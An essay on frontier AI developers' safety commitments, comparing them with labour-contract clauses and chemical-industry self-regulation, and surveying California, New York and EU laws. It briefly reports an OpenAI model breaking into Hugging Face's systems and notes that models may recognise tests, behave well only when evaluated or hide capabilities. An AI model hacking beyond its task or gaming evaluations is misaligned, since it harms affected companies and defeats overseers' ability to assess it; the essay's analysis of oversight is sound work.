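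A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. Later evidence supports this caution. When Wan and colleagues questioned developers for the 2025 index, eight of thirteen disclosed how they protect their weights, some for the first time. The two studies covered different companies, so the figures do not measure a trend, but they suggest that asking a specific question and publishing the answer can produce more information than a general promise does.

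The scores also don't measure what the promises achieved, because Wang and colleagues did not score the same companies before July 2023 or compare them with companies that never signed. OpenAI might have scored 83% even if it had not signed.

### Whether a promise changes conduct

The chemical industry offers a better test. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, whose members agreed to principles and practices on health, safety and the environment. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the pollution of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. They found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than other companies.

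King and Lenox blamed the lack of explicit penalties. A company could join, share in the programme's good reputation and leave the expensive work to others. AI developers can do the same when they sign a pledge that nobody enforces, because the public cannot easily tell which signatories are careful.

The study has limits even for chemicals. Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that affected how quickly they could cut pollution. The data came from companies' own reports to the government and covered toxic releases, while Responsible Care also dealt with accidents, transport and workers' safety. If the programme encouraged non-members to clean up too, comparing the two groups would miss that benefit.

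It is also uncertain how well the result carries over to AI. The chemical industry had far more companies than the dozen or so frontier AI developers, and a careless member is easier to overlook in a large group. But King and Lenox could compare members and non-members in the same register, because federal law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases whether or not their owners had joined. Researchers studying AI developers have no comparable common record of how dangerous the models are or how well their safeguards work.

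Some AI developers' promises have visibly led to action. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic says it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, even though it had concluded that the model did not reach the threshold at which its policy required such an analysis. Anyone could check whether the company had kept this promise, because it specified a document and when it would be due. The White House commitments, by contrast, included a promise to advance safety research, which would be almost impossible to break.

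### Why an evaluation is harder to check than a wage

A wage of $28 an hour is the same at Ford and at GM, and the thousands of workers who receive it have a reason to complain if they are underpaid. A promise to test a model for dangerous abilities has neither advantage, because the result depends heavily on how hard the tester tries.

Suppose a model can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure correctly on one attempt in ten. A company that allows it one attempt at each task will report a success rate of about 10%. A company that allows ten attempts and counts the best will report about 65%, if the attempts are independent. If both companies have promised to add stronger safeguards when the rate reaches 50%, only the second must add them. Both have kept their promise to test the model, but the first has saved money by using a weaker test. This is a realistic worry, since some of the tests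 that Anthropic reviewed in 2024 lacked basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts.

Outsiders could catch the difference by rerunning the test, but they rarely have what they need. Of the thirteen developers in the 2025 index, only IBM published enough code and instructions for others to repeat its risk tests. None of the thirteen disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders could not tell how much a model had learned and how much it had memorized. Complete openness also carries risks, because a published set of questions about making pathogens could help someone make them, and future models may train on the answers.

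Common standards would make the promises easier to compare. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes two that METR staff contributed to. STREAM sets out what a company should disclose to show that its tests were rigorous, and so far focuses on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers how independent outside evaluators are, how much access they have, and how openly they report. If developers adopted both, an outsider could at least see that one company had allowed a single attempt and another had allowed ten.

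Even a thorough test may mislead if the model recognizes it, because the model might behave well only during the test or hide what it can do. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August Risk Report and concedes that its models may notice tests more often than it believes.

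## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

Some developers' safety promises depend on the safeguards at other companies. This makes the promises harder to check, since outsiders already have trouble checking one developer's safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic promises to match a more careful rival in some circumstances. Unions and employers have long written similar terms into contracts, but those terms are easier to apply because they mostly concern pay.

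### Me-too clauses in labour contracts

Ford's first contract with the UAW, in 1941, contained a me-too clause that could only raise wages. If Ford's major competitor paid toolmakers 5 cents an hour more, Ford had to pay its own toolmakers another 5 cents. In 1982, the meatpacker Iowa Beef demanded a me-too clause that could only lower wages.

A most-favoured-nation clause in a union contract requires the union to offer the employer any cheaper terms it later accepts from a rival firm. The name comes from trade treaties, in which one country promises another any lower tariff that it gives to a third.

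These clauses make exceptions expensive for the union. Suppose a struggling firm with 1,000 workers asks for a pay cut of $1 an hour. Agreeing would cost the union's members a total of $1,000 an hour. If another firm with 50,000 workers has a most-favoured-nation clause, the same exception would cost them $51,000 an hour. The union will probably refuse, which protects the common wage, but if it gives in, the cut spreads automatically. GM and Ford seem to have had no such clause in 1981, since they had to ask the union to reopen their contracts after Chrysler got its concessions.

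AI developers have no counterpart to the union. A developer that weakens its safeguards may free its rivals to do the same, but it doesn't have to pay for the damage when they do.

### Permission to weaken safeguards

OpenAI's clause resembles Iowa Beef's because it can only lower the standard. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to meet four conditions:

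1. Confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed.
2. Acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
3. Judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. Keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 40%. The fourth condition would let OpenAI weaken its filters until they stopped only 41%, so the third condition has to provide most of the protection. OpenAI would need to argue that anyone who got past its weaker filters could already have had the same help from the rival. That is plausible if the rival's model is cheap and just as good, but much less plausible if it costs more, works less well, or may soon get better filters.

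OpenAI makes all of these judgements itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, gives a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. The promise to acknowledge an adjustment is important because OpenAI's customers might never notice a weaker filter, whereas Iowa Beef's workers would have seen a cut in their pay. The announcement doesn't mention any date or event that would restore the old requirements. Chrysler's 1979 exemption had an end date, although the company missed it.

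Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is looser than OpenAI's, which sets a requirement that OpenAI may relax after a particular event. Google DeepMind leaves itself room to wait for other developers before it acts, warning that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether they adopt similar ones. The framework treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they do much less for society unless other developers use them too.

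Meta did not need a separate escape clause in the framework it was using in late 2025, because the word "uniquely" in its critical threshold already had a similar effect. If a rival's release kept Meta's model below that threshold, the threshold's requirements would not apply, so Meta would have nothing to relax or announce.

Anthropic had an escape clause from the beginning, in a footnote. GovAI explains that the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with defence. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the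 risk.

The 2024 clause loosened the commitment more than it may appear to. If a reputable company were about to release a model that could help a biology graduate make a weapon, with weaker filters than Anthropic's, the 2023 clause would have required Anthropic to keep its safeguards, because the rival was neither a clearly bad actor nor about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic could have lowered them.

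### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all the companies acted, but a company that acts alone achieves little or even makes things worse. Anthropic argued that the total risk from AI depends on many developers. If it stopped to build safeguards while less careful companies carried on, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, which could leave the world less safe than if it had continued. The company conceded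 that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The second argument was about honesty. According to GovAI's summary of the case made by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause.

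Anthropic kept its existing protections. It weakened its promises about stronger models by separating what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security good enough to stop a state from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also gave up its promise to make a positive case, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The rewrite replaced that threshold with a higher one and made a strong safety argument another recommendation.

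GovAI points out that the escape clause made even the old promises conditional in principle. But the rewrite changed what happens when Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are.

| What Anthropic knows about its closest rivals | Policy from October 2024 | Policy since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They have comparable safeguards | Keeps its full safeguards | Promises to match or exceed theirs |
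| They lack comparable safeguards | May lower its own | Keeps only its unconditional commitments |
| It cannot tell | Keeps its full safeguards | Keeps its unconditional commitments and uses its judgement about the rest |

The last row is probably the most common situation, since companies seldom know much about one another's unreleased models. In that situation, the weaker standard now usually applies, whereas the old policy kept the stricter one in place.

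Critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pause commitment was binding. Some also dispute the company's account of how weak the old promise was. GovAI adds that breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action, while the company will attract less attention if it acknowledges high risk in a report and defends a release anyway. A pause would also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously.

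GovAI also argues that a company that believes there is a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. It thinks Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before the company releases models above a certain capability.

Despite these objections, GovAI viewed the rewrite more positively than it had at first. It thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and preferred an open change to a promise the company would not keep. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that each release added little risk even when that was false. GovAI also valued the new risk reports and the public list of safety goals. It said the overall effect would depend on what Anthropic and its rivals did next.

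The case for honesty is good, but it doesn't require Anthropic to remove every condition under which it would stop. The company could have written a narrower promise that it was prepared to keep. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it used that freedom in November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models. So a company can pause without having promised to, but a rival deciding in advance whether to be careful cannot count on an optional pause.

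### The three scenarios in Anthropic's current policy

The promises that do depend on rivals are in an appendix to Anthropic's current policy, which describes three scenarios.

| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
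| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | To meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

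None of these requires a delay when a close rival is careless, or when Anthropic cannot tell whether the rival is. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which may also be the most likely one. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

The second scenario is especially fragile because it requires evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence that each one is careful, its chance of getting it about all four is only 41%. One secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from the promise, even if the other three are open and careful, whereas the UAW could make an exception for Chrysler and still keep its pattern at Ford and GM.

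In the first scenario, Anthropic's promise to wait lasts only as long as its lead. Suppose it is six months ahead and its safeguards need nine more months of work. If it stops and its rivals continue at the same speed, the lead will be gone after six months, and will probably stop being "significant" before then. Anthropic could then resume before the safeguards were ready, so the promise doesn't guarantee enough time for safety work.

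Upleveling is the closest counterpart to Ford's 1941 clause, because it can only raise the standard. OpenAI's new monitoring shows how it might work. In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring monitoring software during its most important training. The software samples every token, or small piece of text, that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing required at roughly 20%.

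If Anthropic had strong evidence that the rival's monitoring was significantly better than its own, and could run it with a similar 20% overhead, Anthropic would have to make a significant effort to match it. If the overhead would be 40% for Anthropic, the promise wouldn't apply. Ford had no such exemption, since its clause required it to pay the competitor's wage even if that was harder for Ford. An exemption for higher overhead is reasonable when companies build their systems differently, but outsiders can't check the overhead estimate.

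#### When a model counts as highly capable

The first two scenarios apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. A model would qualify if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

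Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company that achieved that in a single year would have doubled the speed.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold, basing the decision on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published a system card saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the company's direction.

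It is still hard to tell from the two statements whether the first two scenarios now apply. Anthropic may "imminently" have a highly capable model or may expect one much later, because the filing doesn't identify which future models Anthropic means.

Outside reviewers also found the question close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) described it as plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold on 15 July. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of the report, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. A promise to delay a model may therefore depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2, and on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

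### How marginal risk adds up

Anthropic's current policy also allows it to defend a decision by comparing its models with other developers'. This marginal-risk argument is sometimes sound. If a dangerous model is already free to download, withholding an identical one does little to stop an attacker.

But each comparison starts from the risk that earlier releases created. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, and companies agree that any release is acceptable if it raises the existing risk by no more than 5%. The first release raises the risk to 1.05%. After ten such releases the risk is about 1.63%, although every company has kept to the rule. OpenAI's promise not to "meaningfully" increase overall risk has the same weakness if OpenAI judges each adjustment separately.

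Marginal-risk reasoning also depends on forecasts about rivals. A company might release a model today because it expects a competitor to release one next month, and the competitor may be reasoning the same way. Each can justify its release by citing the other's expected release, even if neither would have released first without that expectation.

Anthropic's policy has some protection against abuse. The company promises to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms even when its own contribution is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to proceed, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors' in its risk report and explain how much the comparison mattered. It must also describe the benefits of proceeding and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation.

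When the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must explicitly approve it. Ordinarily the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve a risk report themselves. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly, but they set no limit on total risk.

### Did the developers copy one another's retreats?

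| Date | Developer | Change or wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Widens its emergency clause to cover rivals without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Framework says its adoption of safeguards may depend on other developers |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Announces that it may adjust requirements after a rival's high-risk release |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its pause commitment |

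Meta is missing from the table because its 2025 framework already contained the word "uniquely", so Meta had no stricter published framework to retreat from.

The first three changes came within about six months, and Anthropic again moved first, which is consistent with imitation. But the companies did not copy one another's distinctive terms. OpenAI's four conditions have no close counterpart in Anthropic's clause, which included a promise to seek government action. A company that had borrowed Anthropic's clause would probably have kept more of it.

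Common pressure from growing competition is a better explanation. All three companies faced more competitors than in 2023, some of which had published no safety framework. In January 2025 DeepSeek, the kind of rival the new clauses were meant for, released R1, a strong model that anyone could download. The release may have influenced OpenAI's announcement in April, but it cannot explain Anthropic's change in October 2024, and Google DeepMind published its framework only about two weeks after R1, which left little time for a response.

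In 2026 Anthropic, the first mover, may have learned from a follower, Google DeepMind. Anthropic's division between its own plans and "industry-wide recommendations" resembles how Google DeepMind had described some safeguards a year earlier. Anthropic could also have come up with the division independently, because it follows naturally from the belief that one careful company cannot protect the world alone.

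GovAI feared that other developers would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. OpenAI is the obvious case to check because it announced in August that it was rewriting its framework. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the new safeguards to two developments at OpenAI itself. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. So far, the changes have made OpenAI's practices stricter.

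OpenAI was still using its existing framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. The rewritten framework might keep, tighten or drop the clause about rivals, so the best test of GovAI's fear is yet to come. Anthropic's rules are also still changing. In its October roadmap, Anthropic promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

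### A game with two developers

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows why promises to match a rival are hard to sustain. Two developers each choose strict or lax safeguards. Strict safeguards cost a developer 3. A lax developer takes business worth 4 from a strict rival, and each lax developer causes a loss of 2 to each company, for instance through accidents that damage public trust.

If both developers are strict, each pays 3, for a total of −3. If both are lax, neither gains business from the other, and each suffers 2 of harm from its own laxity and 2 from its rival's, for a total of −4. If only one is strict, it pays 3, loses 4 in business and suffers 2 of harm, for a total of −9. Its lax rival gains 4 in business and suffers 2 of harm, for a total of 2.

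| | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from being strict | −3 | −9 |
| Payoff from being lax | 2 | −4 |

A developer's payoff is 5 higher if it is lax, whatever its rival does, so two self-interested developers will both be lax. Each then gets −4, but would get −3 if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose each developer promises to be strict for as long as the other is, and to become lax if it catches the other cheating. Let *p* be the probability that a developer catches the other cheating and responds before losing any business. The cheating developer gets −4 if this happens and 2 if it doesn't, so its expected payoff is 2(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 2 − 6*p*. The payoff from staying strict is −3. The promise therefore holds only if −3 ≥ 2 − 6*p*, so *p* must be at least 5/6, or about 83%.

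That requirement is easy to meet for wages, since workers know what they earn, but hard to meet for AI safeguards. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which of its three scenarios applies. If developers caught only half of all cheats in time, the average payoff from cheating would be −1, which is still better than −3.

An outside penalty can remove developers' need to monitor one another. If a regulator reliably fines a lax developer 5, its payoff is −3 against a strict rival and −9 against a lax one, the same as if it were strict. Being strict is then no worse than being lax, whatever the rival does, and any larger fine makes it better. If the regulator catches only half of the offenders, the fine must be 10 to have the same effect.

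Smaller penalties also help. A fine of 2 that is certain to be imposed lowers the required value of *p* from 5/6 to 1/2, so a moderate law and moderate transparency could together be enough even if neither would be alone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes this kind of combination, pairing collective action among the labs with government measures that change the labs' incentives and make monitoring easier.

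Rewards for careful conduct would have the same effect as fines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic, which he runs, tries to create such rewards. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If strictness attracted staff and customers worth 5, a company would do as well by being strict as by being lax, even without a law. Amodei calls such effects very strong, but his evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and he acknowledges commercial pressure in the other direction.

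#### What the model leaves out

The game has only two players. A third developer that is always lax would take 4 from each strict rival's payoff and lower everyone's payoff by 2. The original two would then each get −9 if both were strict and −6 if both were lax, so they would rather be lax together even if they could trust each other completely. Non-union carmakers created the same difficulty for the UAW, and this is the strongest support in the game for Anthropic's view that it cannot follow the industry-wide recommendations alone.

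The game also leaves out the public. With two developers, one strict company halves the harm even when its rival is lax, because only the rival is doing damage. So unilateral strictness benefits everyone else even though it hurts the company. To conclude that pausing would make the world less safe, Anthropic must also assume that its presence at the frontier, through its safety research and influence on policy, prevents more harm than its own models would cause. That may be true, but a collective action problem alone doesn't establish it.

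The assumption that a second lax developer does as much harm as the first could also be wrong. If a second dangerous model added nothing to the danger, two lax developers would each get −2, better than the −3 they get from being strict. They would then have no reason of their own to want a strict standard, although the public would still suffer the first model's harm. A marginal-risk analysis has to estimate how much harm the second model adds, and the company doing the analysis has a strong interest in a low estimate.

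Real safeguards also vary by degree, and a company may believe it is strict when its safeguards don't work. A developer that wrongly concludes its rival has cheated may lower its own standards, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. OpenAI's promise to confirm that the risk landscape has changed before it adjusts anything partly protects against that mistake.

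## What law requires and what competition law forbids

When a union and an employers' association negotiate an agreement for their industry, several European governments make it binding on companies that never signed, including those that wouldn't otherwise match its terms. This practice is called extension.

Suppose a Dutch industry employs 100,000 people, and the employers of 60,000 of them sign an agreement to pay at least €18 an hour. The labour minister generally extends an agreement only if the signatories employ at least 55% of the industry's workers, so this one would qualify. If the minister extends it, the employers of the other 40,000 must also pay at least €18, as must any company that enters the industry while the extension lasts. The union does not have to threaten each of them with a strike, and none of them can undercut the signatories by paying less.

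The conditions for extending a collective agreement differ between countries. In Germany the union and the employers' association normally apply together, and a committee with equal numbers from each side must agree that the extension is in the public interest. France extends agreements so routinely that they cover nearly all private-sector employees, although only about one worker in ten belongs to a union.

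Extension can be hard on the companies it binds. In *30,000 Minimum Wages* (2021), the economist Pedro Martins found that in Portugal, where extensions were common, employment in the affected industries fell by 2% on average after an extension, mainly because companies hired fewer people. The effect was about a quarter larger in small firms. A wage that two large parties negotiated for themselves may not suit a small company that had no part in the talks.

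### Turning a voluntary practice into a duty

AI developers have never signed a common safety agreement that a government could extend, so California built on what they were already doing separately. In *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the state's legislature found that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough. SB 53 therefore requires every large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. New York's RAISE Act does much the same, and the European Union's AI Act works alongside a voluntary code of practice.

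| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main safety duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they must do | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a framework; register with the state; report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents |
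| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 |

The 10^26 operations are the individual calculations a computer performs during training. In California, a smaller company that trains an equally large model must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a framework.

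California's SB 53 extended the practice of having a framework to every large developer. Each framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company, but the law does not specify where a developer must set its thresholds or how strong its safeguards must be. xAI's limit of one answer per 20 restricted questions and Anthropic's threshold based on what a model can do could presumably both satisfy it.

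Those terms do become enforceable. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a large developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework as well as for failing to publish one. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

#### New York follows California

New York's original version was stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment, signed in March, adopted California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A large developer must still follow the framework it publishes.

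*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the "overwhelming convergence" of the two states' laws. The states so came closer to a common pattern than the developers had, partly because New York cut its penalties. However, New York's maximum penalty for later violations is still three times California's.

New York kept some terms of its own, including rules on disclosing who owns a developer. It also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The office made its first full-time hire in September, when Governor Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Developers can now register,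 and in November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Illinois followed with SB 315, which requires developers to use outside evaluators, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank. The other two states had considered this requirement and dropped it. California only requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. Since a developer normally sells the same model in every state, an evaluation done for Illinois could also inform the public in California.

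CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 too. But an analysis for the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among SB 53's supporters and several industry associations among its opponents. Anthropic already published a framework, so a law requiring one would burden it less than a rival without one.

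#### The European code and its signatories

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they will meet the AI Act's duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and is much more specific than SB 53. It requires a framework, a report on each model for the EU's AI Office, and outside evaluation except in certain cases. Signatories have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

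The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, all of which signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta refused the code but still has to meet the AI Act's duties and show the Commission how it does so. In this respect the Act resembles an extended labour agreement, which also binds companies that stayed out of the negotiations. But Meta may comply by means other than the code, whereas an extended agreement imposes its exact wage on everyone.

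The code may also explain how Mistral could sign it without publishing a safety framework. A signatory must give its framework to the AI Office, but must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European officials may therefore know much more about Mistral's safeguards than the public does.

#### How large the penalties are

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, while a single violation in California could cost $1 million. If such a company saved $10 million by skipping tests it had promised, one California fine would leave it $9 million better off. In the two-developer game, a fine removed the temptation only if it at least equaled the gain from being lax. A court might count several violations, and the publicity could cost more than the fine, but California's penalties alone seem too small to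 make a large company accept an expensive safeguard.

### What the legal duties changed

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a second document in response to the new laws and kept their voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the European code. OpenAI says it will keep using its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

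The laws made OpenAI cover more risks than it had chosen to. Its voluntary framework of April 2025 had dropped persuasion as a tracked risk, but the legal document includes "harmful manipulation", a risk listed in the European code. OpenAI sets detailed levels for cyberattacks and weapons, but so far it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

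The definition of a catastrophe also broadened. The voluntary framework defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document follows SB 53 and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would meet only the second definition.

By contrast, the law seems to have made little difference on biological weapons. The legal document keeps the voluntary framework's threshold for helping novices. OpenAI also acknowledges that its approach draws on the responsible scaling policies that METR first proposed. Similar terms in two companies' legal documents are therefore not proof that the terms came from the law.

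GovAI notes that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy and removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations. It still had to address these risks in its legal framework because SB 53 includes all of them in its definition of catastrophic risk.

#### A floor with room above it

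Keeping two documents also limits what California can enforce. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the state probably could not fine it for breaking its legal framework. California might still argue that OpenAI had made a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But SB 53 protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a sincere promise later abandoned would be a difficult case.

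A developer's lawyers have a reason to put only what the law requires in the legally mandated document and to leave more ambitious commitments in a voluntary one. The company can later weaken the voluntary document without explaining itself to a regulator, but if it makes a material change to its Californian framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

Neither company has clearly retreated to the legal minimum. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it blamed competition and did not suggest that the law had made the promise unnecessary. OpenAI tightened its practices in August, after its model broke into Hugging Face. Both companies have so far continued to do more than the law requires, though a year is too short to be confident that this will continue.

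The content of the frameworks is not fixed either, since developers may rewrite them. The law's definitions are harder to change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update them, while the final law leaves this to the legislature, with advice from a state department. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year. A company could then match a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026 with about 0.7 × 10^26 in 2027. That is below SB 53's threshold, so the company could train an equally dangerous model without the law applying to it.

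SB 53's definition of an incident has already proved too narrow. The law did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is probably because most of the incidents that a developer must report involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, so a model can take over another company's computers without triggering the duty. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake.

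In August, after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack is the obvious explanation, but OpenAI had also just begun requiring costly monitoring of its own training, and would be at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to do the same. Ford had a similar reason to hope that the UAW would win its raise at GM.

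SB 53 may inform governments more than the public. Large developers regularly send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public has no right to see them. The state's first yearly report on incidents, due in January 2027, will give only anonymous totals. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy, with companies designing their safeguards and the government checking their claims. They think California needs more capacity for evaluating models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

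### Federal power in 2026

The federal government could remove this floor. CSIS recounts that in 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them with a lighter national law. If the national law required only what the state laws have in common, most large developers would notice little change. But Illinois's requirement that they use outside evaluators would end unless Congress adopted it too.

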